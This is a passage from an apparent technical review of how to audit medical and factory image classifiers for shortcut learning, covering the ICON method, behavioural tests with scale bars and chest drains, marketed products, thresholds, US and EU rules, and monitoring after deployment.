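2. It finds a weighted sum of neurons and a weighted sum of properties that vary together as strongly as possible, a technique called *partial least squares*. It then subtracts what this pair explains and searches the remainder for another pair, until a new pair would add less than 1%.
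3. For each pair, it calculates how much of the layer's total variance the properties explain.
4. It divides that amount among the properties. The property with the largest weight comes first and receives all the variance it can explain. Each later one receives only what it adds.

In steps 2 to 4, the diagnosis counts as one of the properties. A property's importance is the sum of its shares over all the pairs, and

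Σₖ importance(k) + unexplained share = 1

Suppose a black circle around the image explains 50% of the variance in a pair and a timestamp explains 40%. Together they explain only 52%, because they usually appear in the same images. Testing them separately would make both look important. If the circle has the larger weight, ICON assigns 50% to the circle and 2% to the timestamp.

This rule is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, because the data cannot show which property the overlap belongs to. Giving all of it to the strongest candidate reduces false alarms, but if a network relies on both properties, ICON may largely miss the weaker one.

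The team first tested ICON on simulated images, where they controlled what caused what. Of 100 properties, 15 affected the images, so the other 85 had a true importance of zero. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the properties. The error in the table ranges from 0 (perfect agreement with the true importances) to 1 (complete disagreement).

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
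|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON's main advantage was that it ignored irrelevant properties correlated with relevant ones. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance of the irrelevant properties grew at least eightfold with linear probes but hardly at all with ICON. At the output, however, partial R², a standard regression measure, was slightly more accurate than ICON. Auditors mainly want to know what affects the output, so the results for inner layers make ICON's practical advantage look larger than it is. ICON does need less data in those layers. One layer before the output, its error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it.

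### A microscope artifact the network had never seen

Rane and colleagues then trained ten VGG16 skin classifiers, adding a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. ICON's estimate of the circle's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. These figures are shares of the total importance given to nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes. They exclude the unexplained variance, which was about 42% of the output's variance for the network trained with circles on 40% of its melanoma images.

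The most informative test used the network that had never seen a circle in training. The team audited it on nine sets of images in which the correlation between circles and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's estimate of the circle's importance in the last two layers was below 1% on all nine sets. The linear probe's estimate reached 12%, and two measures based on concept directions stayed high. The network had learned to recognize melanoma, and melanoma was correlated with the circle in these images, so a probe could predict the circle even though the network did not rely on it.

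A repeat of the test used a timestamp that had never appeared in training. ICON's estimate again stayed below 1%, while one concept-direction measure stayed at about 9% and the other varied between 0.5% and 11%.

Rane and colleagues assumed that the artifact's true importance was zero because the network had not trained on it. The network could not have learned the correlation, but an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output, as coloured patches did in Nauta and colleagues' retrained network. Comparing the clean network's outputs on the same images with and without the circle would test the assumption.

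### Checking ICON on brain scans

Nobody knows which properties of real brain scans a network relies on, so Rane and colleagues compared ICON with other tests. They trained one network on MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binge. It was right 60.0% of the time, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

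The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the original data, about 0.23, supports this. If both were evenly split, a rule that used only sex would be right about 61.5% of the time, so the network could have reached its 60.0% accuracy by recognizing only sex. The linear probe also gave sex a high score, but it scored several health measures highly too, so an auditor could not have told from the scores which of these the network used.

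Another network estimated people's ages from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's output to age and under 1% to the other properties combined. Apart from age, the linear probe scored employment status, sex and reaction time highest. The team ran two checks on the five properties that each method ranked highest after age, eight in total because the lists overlapped.

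The first was an *out-of-distribution test*. The team drew two groups of people with matching ages, choosing the people in one group so that the property was no longer related to age. If the network used the property as a clue to age, its error should be larger in that group. The team could construct such groups for six of the eight properties. The average error changed by at most 0.07 years, and no change was statistically significant.

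The second check was a conditional independence test. For each property, the team predicted both the network's output and the property from age and the other seven properties, then checked whether the two sets of prediction errors were correlated. The errors were correlated for scan date, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol, the three properties that ICON had ranked highest after age. Sex, income and employment status, which only the probe ranked highly, showed no significant effect in either check.

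The agreement is fairly weak. ICON's scores for the three properties were 0.004, 0.001 and 0.001, and two properties without a significant effect also scored 0.001. The team also couldn't run the first check for employment status, the most likely shortcut according to the probe, because the youngest groups included no retired people. ICON left about 22% of the output's variance unexplained. Much of this may be ordinary error, since the network accounted for only 75% of the variation in age, but part of it could be a shortcut that wasn't on the list.

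Rane and colleagues describe three limitations. ICON detects only linear relationships, so it may underestimate a property that the network encodes nonlinearly. It can't separate such properties from ones missing from the list, because both contribute to the unexplained share. It also can't discover a property that nobody has labelled, so it is better for assessing suspected shortcuts than for finding new ones. Because ICON changes neither the image nor the network, Rane and colleagues recommend following it with a targeted test.

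### Four combinations of evidence

| Internal inspection | Behavioral test | What an auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Effect | The model relies on the property in images like those tested, and the internal feature is a good place to try a repair. |
| Alarm | No effect | The model contains the property but may not use it, or the behavioral test was too weak. |
| No alarm | Effect | The model relies on the property, or on something else that the test changed, and the inspection missed it. |
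| No alarm | No effect | There is no evidence that the model relies on this property. It may rely on others. |

Huang and colleagues audited the same classifiers both internally and behaviorally. They compared each axis with recorded facts about how the images were made and flagged five axes as suspect. One of these, in the chest X-ray classifier, tracked the view (front to back or back to front). The classifier's AUROC was 0.88 on images where the view matched the diagnosis it usually accompanies and 0.66 on images where it did not. The two groups contain different patients, so these scores alone don't prove that the view caused the gap. However, Xing and colleagues changed many predictions in other networks by editing the view.

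In the same audit, one axis of the skin classifier tracked whether a doctor had removed the lesion or only monitored it. This axis contributed most to 68% of the decisions in favour of actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, but the corresponding AUROC gap was only 0.020. The classifier must use the axis, because the axes add up to its score, but it apparently doesn't rely on whether the lesion was removed or monitored. An auditor who switched off the axis would probably see diagnoses change and could wrongly attribute the change to that property.

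Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, draw a much stronger conclusion from a similar result. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines how much weight each tile of the image receives. In a transformer trained on everyday photographs, they found a head that focused on the corner, where text often appears, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. Painting over the corner text raised the head's attention to the lungs by 52% in these images but not in the others.

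Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the same head in a version trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images with the corner focus and 5.2% of those without it. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, and that behavioral testing cannot detect the problem.

That is possible, but the text may instead have little effect on the diagnosis. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a behavioral test, unlike switching off heads, and it would work however many heads carry the information. Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the text only to measure attention.

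If a well-controlled behavioral test shows an effect and internal inspection finds nothing, the auditor should trust the behavioral test. For example, brightening the X-rays sharply lowered the accuracy of Pahde and colleagues' vision transformer, although their search had found no outlier neurons for brightness.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, describe one way an internal test can miss a feature. They pair a photograph with a copy from which they have removed a cue, such as an object that often appears beside one type of car. At one layer at a time, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, and calculate

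W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score for the copy)

Suppose removing the object lowers the score for that type of car from 8 to 4. If replacing the activations in an early layer lowers it to 4.4, W is 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 7.6, W is 0.1. Wang and Lu found that W stays high in early layers and drops sharply in later ones, after the cue's influence has spread beyond its original location. An auditor who tested only that location in a late layer would wrongly conclude that the network ignored the object.

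ICON's score for household income in the brain-age network rounded to zero, and neither of the two checks found a significant effect. This is reasonable evidence that the network doesn't rely on income, but it doesn't rule out reliance on properties that nobody labelled.

### Localized and diffuse artifacts

In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (2024), Boland and colleagues combined *prediction depth* with KL divergence to try to locate the layers where a shortcut appears. Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which a simple classifier gives the network's final answer and keeps giving it in every later layer. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Across several shortcuts, datasets and types of network, a shortcut's visual complexity was correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how much the network relied on it. Depth may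 therefore help an auditor decide what to test, but it doesn't measure reliance directly.

In their 2025 follow-up, Boland and colleagues found that noise took effect in earlier layers than small squares did. They also used the outputs to measure reliance on the artifacts. The table shows the gap in sensitivity between images whose artifact matched the correlation planted in training and images whose artifact contradicted it. A correlation strength of 100% would mean that artifact and label always went together in training.

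| Artifact | X-rays, trained without it | X-rays, 75% strength | Skin, trained without it | Skin, 75% strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.131 | 0.445 | 0.409 | 0.253 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.020 | 0.387 | 0.056 | 0.273 |
| Square in a random place | 0.015 | 0.201 | 0.050 | 0.186 |

The squares made little difference to networks that had not trained with them, so a large gap with squares is good evidence of a learned shortcut. With noise on skin images, however, the gap was larger for networks that had never trained with noise than for those that had learned to associate it with the label. Noise can evidently disrupt a network without being a shortcut, so an auditor who only added noise to a skin image could raise a false alarm.

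Comparing the network with one trained on clean data would reveal this mistake, but outside auditors seldom have a clean network. The internal evidence has the same weakness, because Boland and colleagues used such a comparison to recognize unusual confidence in the early layers.

| Approach | Access and labels | Main cost | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering images | Outputs; few or no artifact labels | Convincing edits | The model reacts to the edit itself | An artifact nobody suspected, or one the edit doesn't resemble |
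| Comparing subgroups | Outputs; diagnosis and artifact labels | Labelling | The groups differ in other ways | An effect hidden by small groups or easier cases |
| Testing on outside data | Outputs; diagnosis labels | Obtaining the data | Patients or labelling differ | A shortcut that both sources share |
| Linear probes and concept directions | Internals; artifact labels | Labelling | The artifact is correlated with something the model uses | A property encoded in a complicated way |
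| ICON | Internals; diagnosis and artifact labels for a few hundred images | Labelling every suspect | Rare in the published tests | The weaker of two related properties, or an unlabelled one |
| Searching neurons or sparse features | Internals; no artifact labels at first | Expert time and, for sparse features, extra training | A harmless or unused feature | A feature that is absent, divided or unrecognizable |

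For a localized artifact, internal inspection and behavioral testing work best in sequence. Searching the model's features can reveal a possible shortcut that nobody had considered, such as a ruler or a text tag. Adding the artifact to images or removing it can then show whether the model relies on it. This behavioral test usually takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

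Diffuse artifacts are harder for both internal inspection and behavioral testing. Bender and colleagues' networks could identify the imaging device perfectly even after careful correction, so an auditor learns very little from finding that a device is decodable. People may also fail to recognize brightness or noise in example images, and edits that imitate a scanner can disturb the signs of disease. A cleaner test would be to scan the same patients on two machines and compare the model's answers, much as Winkler and colleagues photographed the same moles with and without ink. An outside auditor would need access only to the model's outputs, but patients would have to agree to two scans, and their condition would have to change little between them.

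## Whether an audit holds for the deployed system

An audit tests one network on one collection of images. In a clinic or factory, the network is part of a larger system that prepares each image, computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The system flags an image x if

f_w( p(x) ) > t

An audit's result applies to the deployed system if the network's learned weights, the image preparation (such as cropping and resizing) and the decision threshold stay the same, and the new images come from a similar mix of patients or parts. Even then, the result covers only the features the auditor listed as possible shortcuts. In practice, any of these four conditions can fail, and the list can miss a shortcut.

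### Chest drains and changing weights

Research models for pneumothorax often do worse on patients without a chest drain. Pedersen and colleagues cite Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, who found this pattern in two public collections. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, another research model, performed poorly on patients without chest drains and notably better on those with them.

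A marketed product, Annalise CXR, did much better. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested version 1.2 on 2,557 chest X-ray studies from Australia and the United States. For simple pneumothorax, the kind that has not pushed the heart to one side, the AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without drains. Nine of the eleven researchers worked for the product's maker, but another was Oakden-Rayner, who had helped to expose the drain problem in research models.

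This is good evidence that the product could find untreated cases in these data, although there were only 65, but weaker evidence that it ignores drains. About 180 patients had a drain but no simple pneumothorax, and a network that relied on drains would tend to rank them above untreated cases. Pairs of one such patient and one untreated case make up only about 3% of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC, so ranking errors among them would barely lower it. Based on the published figures, the AUROC for these pairs alone could be as low as about 0.52. That rules out a reversal as severe as the 0.23 in Kina and Petersen's experiment, but not a substantial effect from drains.

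Seah and colleagues attribute the result to the training labels. The maker had trained the software to recognize 124 findings, including drains, which can teach a network to distinguish a drain from the disease. The largest drop, to 0.968, was for patients who were not upright, and posture was the only subgroup property examined that was not among the 124 labels. The researchers call this evidence circumstantial, since a pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient lies down. The test data came from the same population as the training data, so the result may not hold for other populations.

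The audit may not hold for the maker's current software either. In April 2025, the FDA cleared a version of Annalise Enterprise with different AI models from the version it had cleared before (FDA, 2025). The maker tested the new models on 3,252 cases from four US hospital sites, using test sets from three earlier submissions. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.984, but the public summary gives no separate figure for patients without drains. The new models may be just as good on those patients, but someone would have to repeat the drain test to find out.

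A product's name therefore doesn't reliably identify its weights. Moleanalyzer pro, a melanoma classifier from the German company FotoFinder, is another example. Researchers described its training set as more than 150,000 images in 2021 and as 129,487 images in 2025. They may have tested different versions or counted the images differently. An audit report should give the exact software version, as the Australian study described below does.

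### Cameras, image preparation and thresholds

A detector can miss far more defects when software resizes its images differently, as Kauffmann and colleagues showed with industrial products. Changing the camera can have a similar effect. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested Moleanalyzer pro on two photographs of each of 350 skin lesions, one taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument held against the skin) and one ordinary close-up. The network's maker had trained it only on dermatoscope photographs.

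Sensitivity fell from 88.2% on the magnified images to 60.5% on the close-ups, while specificity rose from 69.0% to 79.4%. The network missed 77 of 195 cancers instead of 23. Close-ups generally received lower scores, so the threshold caused some of the 54 additional misses. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.31 eliminated 18 of them, but the team chose 0.31 using the same images, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The AUROC also fell, from 0.866 to 0.780.

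This result shows lower accuracy but is not evidence of a shortcut. The team had cropped the close-ups to reduce known distractions such as skin markings, and a network may do worse on a kind of photograph it has never seen. But the lower accuracy means an ink test on magnified images cannot show how the same software will behave in a smartphone app.

Even with the same network and camera, the effect of an artifact depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. The FDA's summary for Annalise Enterprise lists five thresholds for pneumothorax. The last column of the table adds a calculation of how many percentage points the false-positive rate would rise at each threshold if an artifact raised every healthy patient's score by 0.05.

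| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Added false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97.1% | 88.2% | Not calculable |
| 0.25 | 96.2% | 91.9% | 3.7 |
| 0.30 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 2.2 |
| 0.35 | 93.1% | 95.6% | 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 90.7% | 96.7% | 1.1 |

The artifact would cause more than three times as many extra false alarms at a threshold of 0.25 as at 0.40, because more healthy patients have scores just below the lower threshold. The number of switched labels shows the effect at only one threshold. If an auditor also reports how much the scores changed, a hospital can work out the effect at its own threshold.

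Thresholds also complicate comparisons between products. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) describes a test of nine tools on 394 chest X-rays, in which sensitivity ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%. The vendors could supply variable thresholds, so some of that difference may reflect threshold settings rather than how well the networks recognize a pneumothorax.

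### Scale bars and the list of suspects

The strongest evidence since the ink study that a marketed product relies on an artifact comes from the same research group. Many dermatoscopes add a scale bar to the image. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added different manufacturers' scale bars to images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas). They ran the resulting seven sets of images, including the unaltered set, through Moleanalyzer pro.

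Without a bar, the network flagged 13 of the 107 moles, a specificity of 87.9%. With four of the six bars, it flagged at least 60 moles and, in the worst case, all of them, so specificity fell to between 0% and 43.9%. Two bars also lowered the AUROC significantly, from 0.953 to 0.848 and 0.520, the latter barely better than guessing. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but the test could not have detected a modest change because there were only 23 melanomas, 20 of which the network caught without a bar.

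Only the bar differed between the sets, so it must have caused the false alarms. The pasting itself may have contributed, but it was not enough on its own, because two of the six bars did not significantly reduce specificity. The experiment does not show why the bars changed the network's output. Scale bars may have been more common beside melanomas in the training data, which would make them a shortcut feature, or some bars may have been so rare in that data that the network's output became unreliable when they appeared. The result is the same for a patient with a harmless mole, but developers need to know the cause to repair the network.

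An auditor who had tested only ink would have missed the effect of scale bars. Listing "scale bar" as a feature to test is also too vague, because the effect ranged from negligible to complete failure depending on the manufacturer. A clinic could therefore change the software's performance by buying a different dermatoscope. Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for such a network unless someone has taken specific measures against the problem.

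### Lower accuracy among new patients

Moleanalyzer pro also did badly in two clinics in Queensland, Australia, but this time the cause is unclear. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) tested version 3.4.1.0 on 373 lesions that doctors had found suspicious enough to remove. The network flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas and 120 of the 259 other lesions, giving a sensitivity of 63.2% and a specificity of 53.7%. The AUROC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other. Melanomas made up about 31% of all the lesions and only about 38% of those the network flagged.

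Studies of the same device in Europe and America had reported sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1% and specificities of 78.8% to 88.9%. A shortcut could explain part of the gap, but so could differences in the patients and their moles. Doctors had excluded the obviously harmless moles, which are the easiest to classify. Three quarters of the melanomas had not grown below the top layer of the skin, and none of the others was more than a millimetre deep. Earlier studies had found that networks do worse on thin melanomas. One clinic had recruited many surfers, who have unusually high rates of melanoma.

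The result from Miller and colleagues is a good reason for an Australian clinic to distrust the product's European figures. It isn't evidence of a shortcut, because they did not alter any images or compare those with and without a particular artifact. Removing any scale bars from the stored images and running the software again would be an easy first check.

In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested four marketed products on chest X-rays from 2,040 patients at Danish hospitals. For airspace disease, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, specificity was 85% to 96% on X-rays with at most one finding and 27% to 69% on those with four or more. Patients with many findings are often very ill and may have tubes and wires in the chest, but they also have other diseases that resemble airspace disease,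 so this comparison cannot show whether the tubes and wires caused the additional false positives.

Specificity for pneumothorax fell much less, remaining at 96% to 99% even with four or more findings. It would probably have fallen further if the tools had treated every chest tube as a pneumothorax. This is only mild evidence against a strong shortcut, because a group defined by the number of findings may include few patients with a tube and no pneumothorax.

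A patient's position can matter too. Health Imaging's *New study highlights the need to include more challenging datasets* describes a pneumothorax tool, approved for sale in Europe, that matched human readers overall but did worse on X-rays taken at the bedside. A hospital with a large trauma unit probably takes more of these X-rays than an outpatient clinic does.

*Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* reports a sensitivity of 54.5% and a specificity of 83.2%, measured against radiologists' reports, on 5,722 X-rays from British primary care patients. The team checked where the software had placed its markers and found that it had marked normal or variant anatomy as abnormal in 69.9% of the 943 false positives. Most of the false positives therefore look like ordinary errors rather than responses to a tag or a tube.

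### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly the shared encoders used in pathology represent which hospital a tissue slide came from. Its benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes, such as tissue or tumour types, from 34 medical centres.

The main measure, the *robustness index*, uses the images whose activations are most similar to those of a given image. Let A be the number of these neighbours that show the same biological class but come from a different hospital, and B the number that come from the same hospital but show a different class. Then

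R = A / (A + B)

The index ranges from 0 for an encoder that groups images purely by hospital to 1 for one that groups them purely by biology. None of the 20 encoders reached 1, though some were much more robust than others. In an earlier test of ten encoders, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found only one that grouped images more by biology than by hospital, and only slightly.

An encoder can represent which hospital an image came from without any product relying on that information, so Kömen and colleagues also trained classifiers on top of the encoders. They found that a less robust encoder can lead to serious diagnostic errors. Choosing a more robust encoder or correcting an encoder's activations afterwards reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

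If a shared encoder has a low index, a company building on it has reason to balance its own training data by hospital and to test at hospitals that supplied none of that data. The test is still necessary when the index is high, because the company's readout can amplify any remaining trace of the hospital. Replacing the encoder with a newer version changes the weights, so the company would have to audit the product again even if it kept the same readout design.

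### Who can run which audit

| Party | What it usually has | Audits it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or factory | Labels or scores, and its own images | Altered images, subgroups, local accuracy |
| Outside researcher | Outputs, if the maker or a customer cooperates, and public images | The same, plus generated counterfactual images |
| Maker | Weights, training data and thresholds | All of these, plus internal inspection, dataset audits and retraining |

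Some deployed systems give an auditor little output to work with. Moleanalyzer pro gives clinics a score from 0 to 1, so an auditor can measure small changes. But Annalise Enterprise moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's list and, according to the FDA's summary, is not intended to direct attention to specific parts of an image. A hospital that sees only which X-rays were flagged has no heat map and can detect an artifact's effect only when the artifact moves a patient's score across the threshold. The hospital's audit would be much more sensitive if the vendor provided scores for the test.

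Buyers have one advantage over makers because they know how their own images are taken. A dermatology clinic knows which scale bar its camera adds, and a hospital knows which wards use portable X-ray machines. A buyer could give the maker a list of these details, and the maker could check the network's internal features for similar cues.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. They concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcut learning. Because the review focused on methods for finding and fixing shortcuts, its papers are not a random sample of medical imaging research, and the conclusion is better read as an expert judgement than as a measured rate. If anything, such a sample should overstate how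 often researchers test for shortcuts.

### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the requirements depend on the type of device. Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite with Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm* reproduces the FDA's rules for software that helps doctors detect and diagnose disease in images. The maker must test the software on data that represent the typical patient population and include enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each. These groups include "subsets defined by clinically relevant confounders" and by how the images were taken. The labelling must summarize results by relevant confounders, such as patient demographics and imaging equipment.

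This comes close to requiring a subgroup test for shortcuts. A chest drain is surely a relevant confounder for pneumothorax, and an FDA reviewer could ask for results with and without one. But the rule doesn't mention drains or any other artifact, and it doesn't require the maker to alter images or search for unsuspected features. The maker must also describe the algorithm's design (its inputs, outputs and major components), but this doesn't require anyone to inspect what the network has learned.

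According to the FDA's letter for Annalise Enterprise, a maker that changes a cleared device must review, approve and document the change even if it doesn't need a new clearance. US law also lets a maker get a plan of future changes approved in advance, then update the network within that plan without a new application. Either route could leave a hospital with an audit of weights it no longer uses, unless the contract requires the maker to announce each update.

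The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, and to take measures against them. Makers must also ensure that the systems are appropriately accurate and robust, and monitor them after release. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. In some assessments, the assessor may request access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if other checks have proved insufficient.

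A maker could reasonably meet the duty to examine data with something like G-AUDIT, and an assessor with access to the parameters could inspect the network's features, but the Act requires neither. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, makers must follow the existing medical device rules, which require clinical evidence and surveillance after sale but no specific test for shortcuts.

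Most factory inspection systems face even fewer requirements. A camera that sorts scratched parts from good ones is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, so whether anyone audits it depends largely on the customer's contract and the factory's own quality procedures.

### Monitoring after release

The simplest form of monitoring is to check each image before the network receives it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tools for doing this, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. These checks could reveal that a hospital's images have begun to differ from those in the audit. However, they can catch only the differences they are designed to measure, and an image of excellent quality can still contain a misleading tag.

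A hospital can also track how many images the software flags, without waiting for diagnoses. Suppose a clinic examines 200 harmless moles and 10 melanomas a month, and the software normally flags 12% of the moles and 90% of the melanomas, or about 33 lesions in all. If a new camera adds a scale bar that raises the false-positive rate to 56%, as the mildest of the four harmful bars did, the total rises to about 121.

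An artifact that makes the software miss cancers is much harder to notice. If a coloured patch lowered sensitivity to 40%, the software would flag about 28 lesions instead of 33, and chance alone often changes the monthly total by that much. The clinic would miss six melanomas a month instead of one, but would learn this only from the final diagnoses.

Repeated subgroup checks use those diagnoses but need many patients. In the British nodule study, only 1.6% of patients had cancer, so even with 5,722 X-rays, the 95% confidence interval for the software's sensitivity to cancer ran from 50.1% to 71%. If a tenth of the cancers appeared on X-rays with a certain artifact, the subgroup would contain about nine cases, so the check could detect only a drastic failure. Hospitals that use the same software version could pool their results if they record the artifact in the same way.

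To avoid the wait, a hospital could keep a few hundred images with known diagnoses, include copies with and without each suspected artifact, and run them again after every update. The maker of Annalise Enterprise did something similar when it tested new models on its earlier test sets, though the public results cover overall performance rather than artifacts. Rerunning stored images can detect a change in the weights, the threshold or the software's image preparation, but not a change in the camera or the patients, because the stored images stay the same.

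Factories can test more of the system because parts, unlike patients, can be kept for retesting. An engineer can pass the same set of good and defective parts under the real camera after any change to the lamp, the lens or the software. In the same run, the engineer could move an ID tag from a defective part to a good one to test whether the classifier relies on the tag. There is little public evidence on how often factories do this. A small set would be enough to catch a large failure: with 50 defective parts, the resizing failure in Kauffmann and colleagues' experiment would have raised the number of misses from about 2 to 13.
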